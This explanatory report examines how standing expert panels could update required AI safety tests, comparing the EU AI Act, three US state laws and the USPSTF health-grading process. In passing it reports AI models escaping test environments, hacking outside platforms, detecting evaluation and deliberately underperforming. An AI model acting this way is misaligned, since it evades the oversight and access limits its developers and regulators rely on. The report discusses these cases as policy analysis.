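# Standing expert bodies for updating required AI safety tests and their evidence standards

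## Why hand required AI tests to a standing expert body?

A standing expert body is a permanent panel or commission of specialists that continually reviews evidence and recommends or sets requirements. Regulators of health, air quality, workplace safety, vehicles and banking use such bodies, mostly because the science behind their rules keeps changing. Lawmakers have now begun to require developers of advanced AI to test their models, and these tests are even harder to keep current because they can go out of date within months. Some therefore propose that a permanent panel update the tests, instead of writing them permanently into law.

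An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Another is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists several ways benchmarks mislead: they capture static outputs and miss real use, a model may have seen the answers in training, and scores can saturate, bunching so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good models.

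Developers run most evaluations voluntarily. A required test is an evaluation that a law, or a rule made under a law, obliges a developer to run or pass. Every required test has an evidence standard, the rule that sets what kind and quality of proof is enough to accept a test or its result. In medicine, for example, drug companies must produce clinical trial results. The companies often help choose what a trial measures, but the regulator makes the final decision on whether the drug reaches the market, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) points out in contrasting medicines with AI.

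### How a test outlives its purpose

*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that in the American system, Congress can amend a statute and an agency can amend its own regulations. An agency cannot rewrite the statute. So if Congress writes a required AI test into a statute, the officials who run the test cannot replace it, even though they are probably the first to notice that it has stopped working.

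American fuel-economy law shows how long this can last. Congress created the programme in 1975, and the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* still requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test passenger cars with the procedures of model year 1975, or with procedures that give comparable results. According to Wittenberg's *Want to know your car's true mileage?* (2016), the highway test never exceeds 60 miles per hour, the room stays at 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and the car's air conditioning stays off. Acceleration stays below 4 miles per hour per second because the test rollers of the 1970s could not withstand more. The resulting figures were about 20% higher than those from a more realistic test, and about 30% higher for hybrids.

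These problems were publicly known. The statute let the EPA change the figures on the labels car buyers see, and in 2006 the agency added three test cycles for those labels, covering aggressive driving, cold weather and air conditioning. Congress amended the underlying Act in 1984, 2005 and 2007 but did not change the compliance test. In its latest report on car technology, the EPA (2026) acknowledges that the compliance procedures "no longer accurately reflect real-world driving" but that the law still requires them.

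The old test's results correlate strongly with those of the newer one, so engineers can predict one from the other. But the error is largest for newer technology such as hybrids, where a regulator most needs a good measurement. Giving a regulator the legal power to update a test also doesn't ensure that it will. When the EPA wrote greenhouse-gas rules for cars in 2012, the 1975 provision did not bind it, but it still chose the 1975 procedures. According to Wittenberg, the EPA argued that it lacked data on how emissions technology would perform in the extra cycles, and that one common test would spare manufacturers some cost. Carmakers supported the old test.

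*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on law and emerging technology, explains such cases in general terms. A rule's purpose is often hard to measure, so drafters choose an easily measured proxy. As the technology changes, the proxy matches the purpose less well. The rule remains just as binding, because its legal force never depended on that match.

### The four parts that can go out of date

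Suppose a legislature requires every AI developer to check, before releasing a model, whether it helps people without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. (The law is invented, though the studies below are real.) The developer must give the model a specific set of 300 written virology questions named in the law. The model passes if it scores below the average of a group of trained virologists, and the regulator accepts the developer's signed report of a single run.

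That short law has four separable parts: the risk (novices making a virus), the test (the 300 questions), the pass mark (the virologists' average) and the evidence standard (one signed report). When the law passes, models score far below the virologists and the arrangement looks sensible.

The test becomes outdated first. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. But these benchmarks leave open whether novices can get expert-level help from a model, or apply it over a long and complicated task. Once every new model beats the virologists on a required quiz, every new model fails the safety test, and the regulator can either block them all or start ignoring the result. Neither choice reflects which models help a novice, because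 no novice took part in the quiz.

The obvious replacement is a study with human participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The group with AI was 4.16 times more accurate. Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. These tasks were done on a computer, which is still quite different from working in a laboratory. A randomised controlled trial of practical work with and without a model would provide still stronger evidence, but it would be slower and more expensive.

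A new test needs a new pass mark. "Below the virologists' average" cannot apply to a ratio between two groups of novices, so somebody has to choose a number. Suppose a model fails if it makes novices more than three times as accurate. No experiment can show that three is the right limit, because the choice depends on how much added danger the public should accept. Somebody also has to choose the comparison group. A new model may add a great deal when that group has a search engine but almost nothing when it already has last year's freely downloadable model, even though the total help available is greater than ever.

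The evidence standard can reverse a test's outcome even when the risk, the test and the pass mark stay the same. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for their estimate of uplift, which is roughly the range of true values that fits their data. Their study covered several models, but suppose a single model had produced these figures and the pass mark were an uplift of three. If the regulator must prove that the uplift exceeds three, the model passes, because the range extends below three. If the developer must prove that the uplift is less than three, the model fails by a wide margin, because the range extends up to 6.87.

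As models improve, the signed report of a single test run also becomes less believable. A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers did too little to draw out its full ability (poor elicitation), or that the model behaves differently under test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, cites rates of up to 80% for models detecting that they are being evaluated, and adds that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. A model's refusals are also weak proof of safety, since 89.6% of the participants studied by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a report on the version that the developer tested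 may be a poor guide to the version that people use. A revised standard might therefore require repeated runs, a record of the elicitation, an outside tester, and a fresh result after each substantial change.

The risk itself probably changes most slowly. But the invented law covers only novices. If later models helped trained biologists do things no biologist could do before, the law would not cover that risk, and even a flawless study of novices would test the wrong people. Revising the risk named in the law comes close to writing a new law, because it changes the law's purpose.

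Regulators can diligently revise one part of a rule while the problem lies in another. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. In the late 1990s, however, it became possible to link many unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on the speed of a single machine no longer controlled much, wherever it was set. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the measure stayed in force for nearly seven years after it had stopped serving its purpose, until new rules replaced it in 2006. A panel with authority over the pass mark alone could have met every year and worked carefully without fixing this problem.

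### The ladder of powers

Suppose a standing panel concludes that a study with novices should replace the 300 questions. The effect of that conclusion depends on the panel's legal power, which has four possible levels.

| Power of the panel | What it does | What follows in law |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Publishes its conclusion | Nothing. The 300 questions stay until someone else acts |
| Advice an agency must answer | Sends its conclusion to the regulator | The regulator must adopt the change or publish its reasons for refusing |
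| Recommendation that triggers a legal duty | Issues a formal recommendation | The statute already ties a duty to such recommendations, so developers must run the new study |
| Direct rule-making | Writes the new test into binding rules | Developers must comply unless a court or the legislature overturns the rule |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an advisory role. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no legislation created it, and it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. AISI calls evaluation a new and rapidly evolving science and routinely revises its methods, which is easy in part because no developer's right to sell a product depends on the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute regards testing on these terms as close to pointless and wants regulators to have the power to keep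 unsafe models off the market. But a panel can have great power over tests without having that power over products. In the invented case, the panel might choose the study while the regulator alone decided whether a model that failed it could go on sale.

Some proposals fall between two levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a non-profit overseer of AI auditors, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The overseer would write the standards, and the government would give final approval.

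A legislature also does not have to grant the same power over all four parts. It could keep the definition of the risk, leave the pass mark to an agency that answers to ministers, and let the panel decide on the test and the evidence standard. Some statutes already fix certain details and leave others to be updated. The same section of the U.S. Code that ties the car test to 1975 orders the Secretary of Energy to review annually the values that convert an electric car's consumption into a petrol equivalent.

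### The case for delegation and the case against

Supporters of delegation appeal to speed and expertise. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, claims that AI laws go out of date almost immediately, even when legislatures pass them relatively quickly. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026), describes evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturated in months. Supporters argue that a legislature with a full calendar cannot match that pace, and that its members are badly placed to choose between a quiz and a trial or to judge whether testers tried hard enough. Requiring a review of the rules every few years may not help much. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that agencies review rules frequently and update them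 quickly, but finds that they often treat existing review duties as a formality. A panel with no other job might do better. This argument holds only if panels revise requirements faster than legislatures do, and only if slowness comes from a lack of time and knowledge. In 2012, the EPA kept the old test even though it had the knowledge and legal freedom to change it.

Opponents worry about accountability and capture. Voters can remove a legislator who sets a pass mark they object to, but not a panel member who does the same. The pass mark is also a judgement about acceptable danger, on which a virologist has no special authority. The risk of capture, in which a body comes to serve the industry it should be checking, seems high in AI because the companies that build and sell the systems are also leading designers of the evaluations, as Abdu and Jacobs (2026) stress in *AI Evaluation and the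 Standards Metaphor*. They argue that reliance on evaluations moves authority away from regulation, and away from specialists in fields such as consumer protection and civil rights, towards AI experts whose competence in those fields nobody has established. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes a premise of the case for a standing body, that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) advises lawmakers to aim at uses and effects and to use technical proxies sparingly, which would leave a panel with fewer tests to maintain. The fear of capture can be checked against older panels. If it is well founded, their requirements should have drifted towards whatever the regulated firms were already doing.

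## Which AI tests does the law require, and who can change them?

The main real laws on advanced AI name no test, unlike the invented virology law, which named its 300 questions. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that regulators treat evaluation as indispensable but don't specify benchmarks, metrics or methods. They interpret this as deliberate, since a detailed rule would soon be obsolete. A law that names no test avoids the problem of the 1975 fuel-economy test, which went out of date. But the developer then picks the test, and has an obvious reason to pick one that its model passes. The laws differ a good deal in how far they allow this.

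### The European duty to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit testing duty. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into products. It puts extra obligations on developers of the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these developers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. The duty began on 2 August 2025.

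The Act defines the risk broadly, as serious harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale, and it sets no pass mark. The "state of the art" standard changes as research advances. If researchers showed that trials with novices measure biological danger better than quizzes do, a quiz could stop satisfying the duty without anyone amending the law. The drawback is that somebody has to decide when the state of the art has changed. The developer decides first, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can disagree later.

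The word "standardised" creates a conflicting requirement. A protocol usually becomes standard after many people have used it and agreed on it, and by then it may no longer be adequate for testing the best models. The Act does not say which requirement takes priority.

The Commission's clearest power is over which models the duty covers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics.

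As the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, the Commission can amend and supplement these criteria by delegated act, a binding measure that changes non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can each block such a measure. This power extends to benchmarks, so the Commission could write a named benchmark into binding law, but only to decide which models the law covers. It can also amend the annex that lists what developers must document about their evaluations, which gives it some control over the evidence standard. Neither power lets it choose the tests covered developers run.

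### The Code of Practice and the standards meant to replace it

A developer can show that it has met the Article 55 duty in three ways, according to the Act's text as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX. It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. Once that standard exists, a developer that complies with it will be presumed to comply with the law. A developer that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

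For now, the most important document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk, and the European Commission describes that chapter as relevant to a small number of providers.

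That chapter is much more specific than the Act. Under it, evaluations should be at least state of the art, which includes producing results that are sound within the test, a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers should elicit the model's capabilities well enough to match what a realistic attacker could achieve, and should guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Independent outside evaluators should normally take part, but the chapter allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one that a developer has already shown to be safe.

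Within these limits, the signatory chooses its own tests. The chapter lists question sets, task-based tests, red-teaming and studies of human uplift as possible methods, but does not specify which to use for which danger. The signatory also sets and justifies its own level of acceptable risk. In the virology example, the developer would choose both the quiz and the pass mark, and the Code would mostly govern how carefully the developer ran the quiz.

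Revising the Code requires no parliamentary vote, so it is easier to change than the Act. The Act directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate the Code's review and adaptation, particularly as standards emerge. But a stricter version would bind only the firms that accepted it. A firm that withdrew would have to justify its own methods to the Commission, which is probably the main reason to stay.

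Interpretation can also change what the Code requires without changing its text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, into a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. It draws on the commitment's wording and purpose, the surrounding law, and practice in other safety-critical industries. A similar document on evaluations could narrow the developer's choice considerably, though it would not have the force of a rule.

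The harmonised standards are late. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, and if those bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications. This is the closest EU law comes to letting officials write the required test directly. A developer may still depart from the specifications if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

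### The scientific panel

The EU already has a standing expert body for AI, the AI Act's scientific panel. It advises the AI Office on systemic risks, which models to classify as carrying them, and how to evaluate models, including through benchmarks. The panel has no vote on which tests developers must run.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel, which has at most 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no more than three members may be nationals of any one of these countries.

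Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start one on their own initiative, but a simple majority must approve it (31 votes on a full panel). The AI Office can then ask for more information. Once it considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request corrective measures or close the alert.

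A third of the panel's members can also authorise a request for information from a developer. The AI Office may refuse the request, but it must give the panel its reasons. It must also decide what to do about an alert, but the Regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing one. On the ladder of powers, the panel therefore ranks slightly below a body whose advice an agency must answer.

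The panel also depends on the office it advises. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members seem to go unpaid for alerts the panel issues on its own initiative.

The panel is too new to judge by its results. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duty to evaluate began. On 9 October it called a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and on several kinds of risk.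 The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures, which may include withdrawing the model from the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal information requests to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Arab48 says the requests to the 30-odd companies concerned safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right, in which case the Commission has questioned fewer developers about their evaluations than Arab48's report implies.

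The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic raise a harder legal question: whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover these cases.

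A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court may have to settle this. If the lawyers are right, the EU requires developers to test their models but has little control over whether they test safely before release.

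In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions involved in what it enforces. Developers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

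This criticism fits the Code well, since each signatory sets its own level of acceptable risk, but it fits less well when the Commission runs an evaluation itself, because the Commission's testers then choose the method. Rules published on EUR-Lex set out how the Commission can obtain access to a model, including its source code, and how it can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The only enforcement actions the Commission has described so far are requests for information, so nobody yet knows how demanding its tests would be.

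### Three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how they approach specified high-risk situations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The framework must cover how the developer assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the developer decides what the assessment consists of.

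A test can therefore become compulsory in California because the developer wrote it into its own framework. The developer can also remove the test without an official's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The legislature must enact any change. This annual review does not extend to how developers test their models. The current definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European threshold.

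New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write. It gives a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, which is more than any California body has under SB 53. But the Act requires no independent assessment, as Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Developers must describe how they use third parties, and they can meet that requirement even if the evaluator they use is cursory.

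Schwab also sees a perverse incentive. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so promising little carries less legal risk than promising a lot. The same reasoning applies to California. Publication may counteract this somewhat, since customers and critics can see when a framework promises little, but the risk of embarrassment constrains developers less than a legal minimum would.

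New York's office might be able to set that minimum. Schwab thinks it could use its legal power to make rules that accredit assessors and define what an adequate framework contains. But on her reading, there is no clear testing duty for the office to apply this power to, and she wants the legislature to create a duty to undergo assessment first. She also says the office currently lacks the necessary expertise.

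Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits against generally accepted standards and best practices. This wording, like "state of the art" in the EU, can keep up with the field without being amended, and it does not leave the standard to the individual developer. However, it works only if generally accepted standards exist, and Schwab notes that there is no authoritative standard for judging whether a developer's framework is adequate. Until one emerges, auditors will have to decide what counts as generally accepted, and the most established practices are largely those of the developers they audit.

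### The federal arrangements

No federal statute requires developers of advanced AI to test their models for these dangers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. According to El Filali and Bedar, the framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but does not specify how much evaluation is enough.

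The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Government staff run these tests and can presumably replace one as soon as they lose confidence in it, much as the UK's AISI does. But the companies take part by agreement, so they could decline a new test.

The June 2026 executive order and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that September are also voluntary. Like the Illinois law, the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

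### How much the developer decides

AI laws tend to leave the choice of test to the developer, and only the EU directly requires evaluation. California and New York mainly require a developer to publish its own plan and follow it, and Illinois requires an audit.

Replacing the virology quiz with a trial on novices would require something different in each system. In the EU, a developer would have to switch once the trial became the state of the art, and the Commission could challenge a developer that didn't. In California, the developer could switch whenever it liked, or never. New York would be similar unless the new office had the authority to write a rule on the subject and did so. In Illinois, the change would come when auditors began to treat the trial as accepted practice. CAISI could make the change itself, but only for companies willing to take part.

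None of these arrangements gives an expert body the power to order the switch. The EU's panel could recommend it, and the Commission could eventually write it into common specifications.

| Law or arrangement | What developers must test | Who chooses the test | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, for that risk | The developer, within the "state of the art"; the Commission in its own evaluations | The developer; the AI Office and signatories through the Code; standards bodies; the Commission | Revision of the Code, a harmonised standard or common specifications; a delegated act changes only which models the duty covers and what developers document |
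| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises on catastrophic risk | The developer | The developer; the legislature for the law's definitions | Publication of the new framework with a justification; a statute, after yearly recommendations, for definitions |
| Illinois SB 315 | No named test; yearly audits | The auditor, by generally accepted standards and best practices | Whoever shapes accepted practice | None; the yardstick shifts as practice does |
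| New York RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework promises on catastrophic risk | The developer | The developer; possibly the new state office | A revised framework; possibly a rule |
| US federal arrangements | Nothing by law | CAISI, for companies that agree | CAISI and the companies | Agreement |

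## How does a health panel turn graded evidence into a duty?

No AI law yet lets an expert panel order developers to switch tests. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) has had a comparable power in American health care since 2010. It grades preventive services such as cancer screening. The grades are recommendations, but an A or a B triggers a legal duty for most private health insurers to cover the service at no charge to the patient.

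Congress created the duty of insurers to act on the panel's grades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* (2025), the panel's policy is not to make recommendations for the purpose of creating coverage requirements. The government first convened the panel in 1984 to write guidance for doctors, long before insurers had this duty. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints its members, normally 16 volunteers from primary care and related fields, to four-year terms. A federal research agency supplies its staff but has no vote.

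### From nomination to vote

Anyone can nominate a topic. Task Force members then rank the topics by how much illness the condition causes, how much new evidence there is, and whether primary-care doctors can provide the service. *Putting Evidence Into Practice* (Barry, Wolff, Pbert and colleagues, 2023) describes this and the later steps. It is an insider's account, written mostly by Task Force members and staff.

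Next, an outside research group called an Evidence-based Practice Center works with the panel to draft a research plan. The plan lists the questions the review must answer and the kinds of study that count. For a screening test, the main question is whether people offered the test live longer or suffer less than people who aren't. If no good trial has measured that, the panel can link smaller findings that the test detects the disease accurately, that early treatment works, and that the harms of testing and treatment are tolerable. Barry and colleagues warn that this indirect route carries a greater risk of bias.

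The indirect route often depends on an intermediate outcome, a laboratory measurement of something the patient can't feel. For hepatitis C, the panel had convincing evidence that newer drugs cleared the virus from the blood, and adequate evidence that people whose virus had cleared were less likely to die. It accepted the link and gave screening a B. The first finding alone would not have been enough, because a treatment can improve a laboratory result without helping the patient.

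The USPSTF (2025) puts each draft online for four weeks of public comment, starting with the research plan. This early commitment is valuable because once the panel has published which studies it will accept, it can't easily exclude one later for having inconvenient results.

The outside centre then carries out a systematic review, searching for and appraising all the relevant studies by a method fixed in advance. The members, rather than the centre, grade the service after judging whether the evidence on each question is convincing, adequate or inadequate. They also commission computer models for questions that trials rarely settle, such as the age at which screening should start, but they do not recommend a service on modelling alone.

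Under the USPSTF's procedure manual, a grade needs the votes of two-thirds of the current membership, which is 11 of 16, so an abstention has the same effect as a "no". Ballots are not secret, but the minutes omit the count, and dissenters cannot publish a minority report. An insurer therefore can't tell whether a grade that will cost it money passed unanimously or by one vote. After the public comments on the draft recommendation, the members vote again under the same rule. The Congressional Research Service puts the whole process at one to two years.

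### The grid

For each service, the members judge the size of the net benefit (benefits minus harms across the population) and how certain they are of that estimate. These judgements together determine the grade.

| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

A and B mean doctors should offer the service. C means they should offer it to selected patients, and D means they should discourage it. An I is a formal statement that the evidence is insufficient for the panel to tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

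Only the four cells in the top left create a duty to pay. The duty remains if certainty drops from high to moderate. It ends if certainty drops from moderate to low or the estimated benefit drops from moderate to small, and most of the money depends on those two boundaries.

Under the manual's rules for estimating net benefit, absolute reductions in risk matter more than relative ones, because halving a tiny risk helps few people. The panel can accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, since patients feel healthy when the doctor offers them the service. It leaves financial cost out of the estimate, even though its statute directs it to review evidence on cost-effectiveness.

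There is no rule for weighing one kind of outcome against another, and how they are weighed matters a great deal for the prostate cancer test. Barry and colleagues reproduce the panel's estimates for 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 who are offered the test. About 240 get a positive result, and a biopsy finds cancer in 100, although 20% to 50% of those cancers would never have caused harm. Eighty men have surgery or radiation, which leaves 50 with erectile dysfunction and 15 with urinary incontinence. Three men avoid a cancer that spreads, and one or two avoid dying of prostate cancer.

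The panel judged this net benefit to be small and gave the test a C. Someone who feared death much more than impotence could accept all these figures and still call the benefit moderate, which would raise the grade to a B and oblige insurers to pay. The panel answers this objection with the C grade itself, which leaves the decision to each man and his doctor. That works well as medical advice but less well for deciding coverage, because insurers' federal duty to pay is all or nothing, and a man who wants the test may have to pay for it himself.

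### How GRADE rates certainty

The Task Force has its own method for judging certainty, but the most widely used one in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs* reprints the GRADE group's definitions. High means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low means that the true effect is probably substantially different from it.

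According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a recent restatement of the method, evidence from randomised controlled trials starts with a rating of high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who chose or happened to get a treatment with people who didn't, starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons and raise it for three. *Association between dental age and malocclusions*, a dental review that applies GRADE, lists all eight.

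| Reason | Direction | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Flaws in the design or conduct of the studies |
| Inconsistency | Down | Results that differ between studies without a good explanation |
| Indirectness | Down | Studies of different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question |
| Imprecision | Down | Few participants or events, and so a wide range of plausible effects |
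| Publication bias | Down | Signs that researchers left disappointing results unpublished |
| Large effect | Up | An effect too big for bias to explain easily |
| Dose-response | Up | More of the treatment goes with more of the effect |
| Opposing confounding | Up | The likely biases would have hidden the effect, yet it still appears |

Some of these reasons come with rules of thumb. *Core GRADE 4* advises suspecting publication bias when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. *A methodological protocol for the development of a national guideline*, a German plan for guidance on cancer surgery, counts an effect as large if it at least roughly doubles or halves a risk, and as very large if it changes the risk by a factor of more than five.

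In colorectal cancer screening, for example, four randomised trials with 458,002 participants found that flexible sigmoidoscopy, a camera examination of the lower bowel, cut deaths from the disease by 26%. That evidence starts with a high rating, but none of the trials included anyone under 50, so reviewers asking about 45-year-olds would probably lower the rating to moderate for indirectness.

In a 22-year study of American health professionals, those who reported having had a colonoscopy died of colorectal cancer at about a third of the rate of the others. This evidence starts with a rating of low, because people who choose to have a colonoscopy may also look after themselves better in other ways. The effect is big enough to count as large, but the German protocol requires consistent results from at least two studies before reviewers can raise the rating for a large effect.

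When certainty is low, GRADE still lets a panel make a recommendation, as long as the panel labels it conditional. According to HIFA's *BMJ* summary of the method, high or moderate certainty usually supports a strong recommendation, while low or very low certainty usually leads to a conditional one. The Task Force instead issues an I statement when certainty is low, and its manual forbids it to fill gaps in the evidence with expert opinion or clinical experience.

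This high bar favours inaction. If trials are slow, expensive or unethical, a useful service can go without a grade for years, and without one no insurer has to pay for it. One argument for the bar is that a mistaken recommendation can injure healthy people who would otherwise have been left alone. Another is that relying on expert opinion would let in the views of specialists who earn a living from the service. And an I statement doesn't stop doctors from offering a service or insurers from covering it voluntarily. These arguments seem strong for screening, where doing nothing is usually tolerable, but they would be much weaker in a field where doing nothing exposed people to the greater danger.

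### From grade to bill

The U.S. Code's *Coverage of preventive health services*, part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, requires health plans to cover services with a current A or B grade without any cost sharing, such as a deductible or a co-payment. The Supreme Court left this arrangement in place in 2025, in the Braidwood case. Congress set the threshold (a B) and the consequence (free coverage), and the panel decides which services reach the threshold.

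The statute requires at least a year between a recommendation and the start of the plan year in which it binds insurers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coverage of preventive health services* (2020) counts that year from the date a new grade is issued. The delay gives insurers time to reset their prices. During the pandemic, Congress cut it to 15 business days for coronavirus vaccines and other services to prevent the disease. So the legislature chooses the length of the delay and can shorten it when it considers a risk urgent.

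A downgrade can take effect faster than an upgrade. If a B grade becomes a C in the middle of a plan year, the insurer must keep paying until the year ends, but if it becomes a D, the duty ends immediately. The law firm Ogletree Deakins gives an example from April 2018, when the panel began recommending against vitamin D supplements for preventing falls among older people living at home, and health plans no longer had to cover them.

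If a recommendation doesn't specify how often, by what method or in what setting a patient should have a service, the insurer can set reasonable limits. A vague recommendation therefore gives insurers more control than a precise one with the same grade.

The same A or B grade allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to add a service to Medicare, the federal programme for older people, but doesn't require it. For doctors, every grade is only advice.

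Although Congress generally leaves the grading to the panel, it has also overruled one unpopular grade. In November 2009 the panel gave routine mammograms for women in their forties a C. The Affordable Care Act, passed four months later, set aside that month's breast-screening recommendations and kept the earlier ones in effect. The panel published new recommendations in 2016, but Congress kept the pre-2009 versions in force for insurers until January 2023, according to the Department of Labor's *FAQs about Affordable Care Act Implementation Part 51* (2022).

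### Lowering the starting age to 45

In 2016 the panel gave colorectal cancer screening an A grade for adults aged 50 to 75. In 2021 it extended the recommendation to people aged 45 to 49, with a B grade. The dates come from the USPSTF's *Final Research Plan* (2019), *Draft Evidence Review* (2020) and *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021), and from the federal guidance to insurers.

| Date | Step |
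|---|---|
| 3 to 30 January 2019 | Public comment on the draft research plan |
| 16 May 2019 | Final research plan |
| 27 October 2020 | Draft evidence review and draft recommendation, with comments until 23 November |
| 18 May 2021 | Final recommendation |
| 31 May 2021 | Official date of issue for insurers |
| 31 May 2022 | Duty begins, for plan years starting on or after this date |

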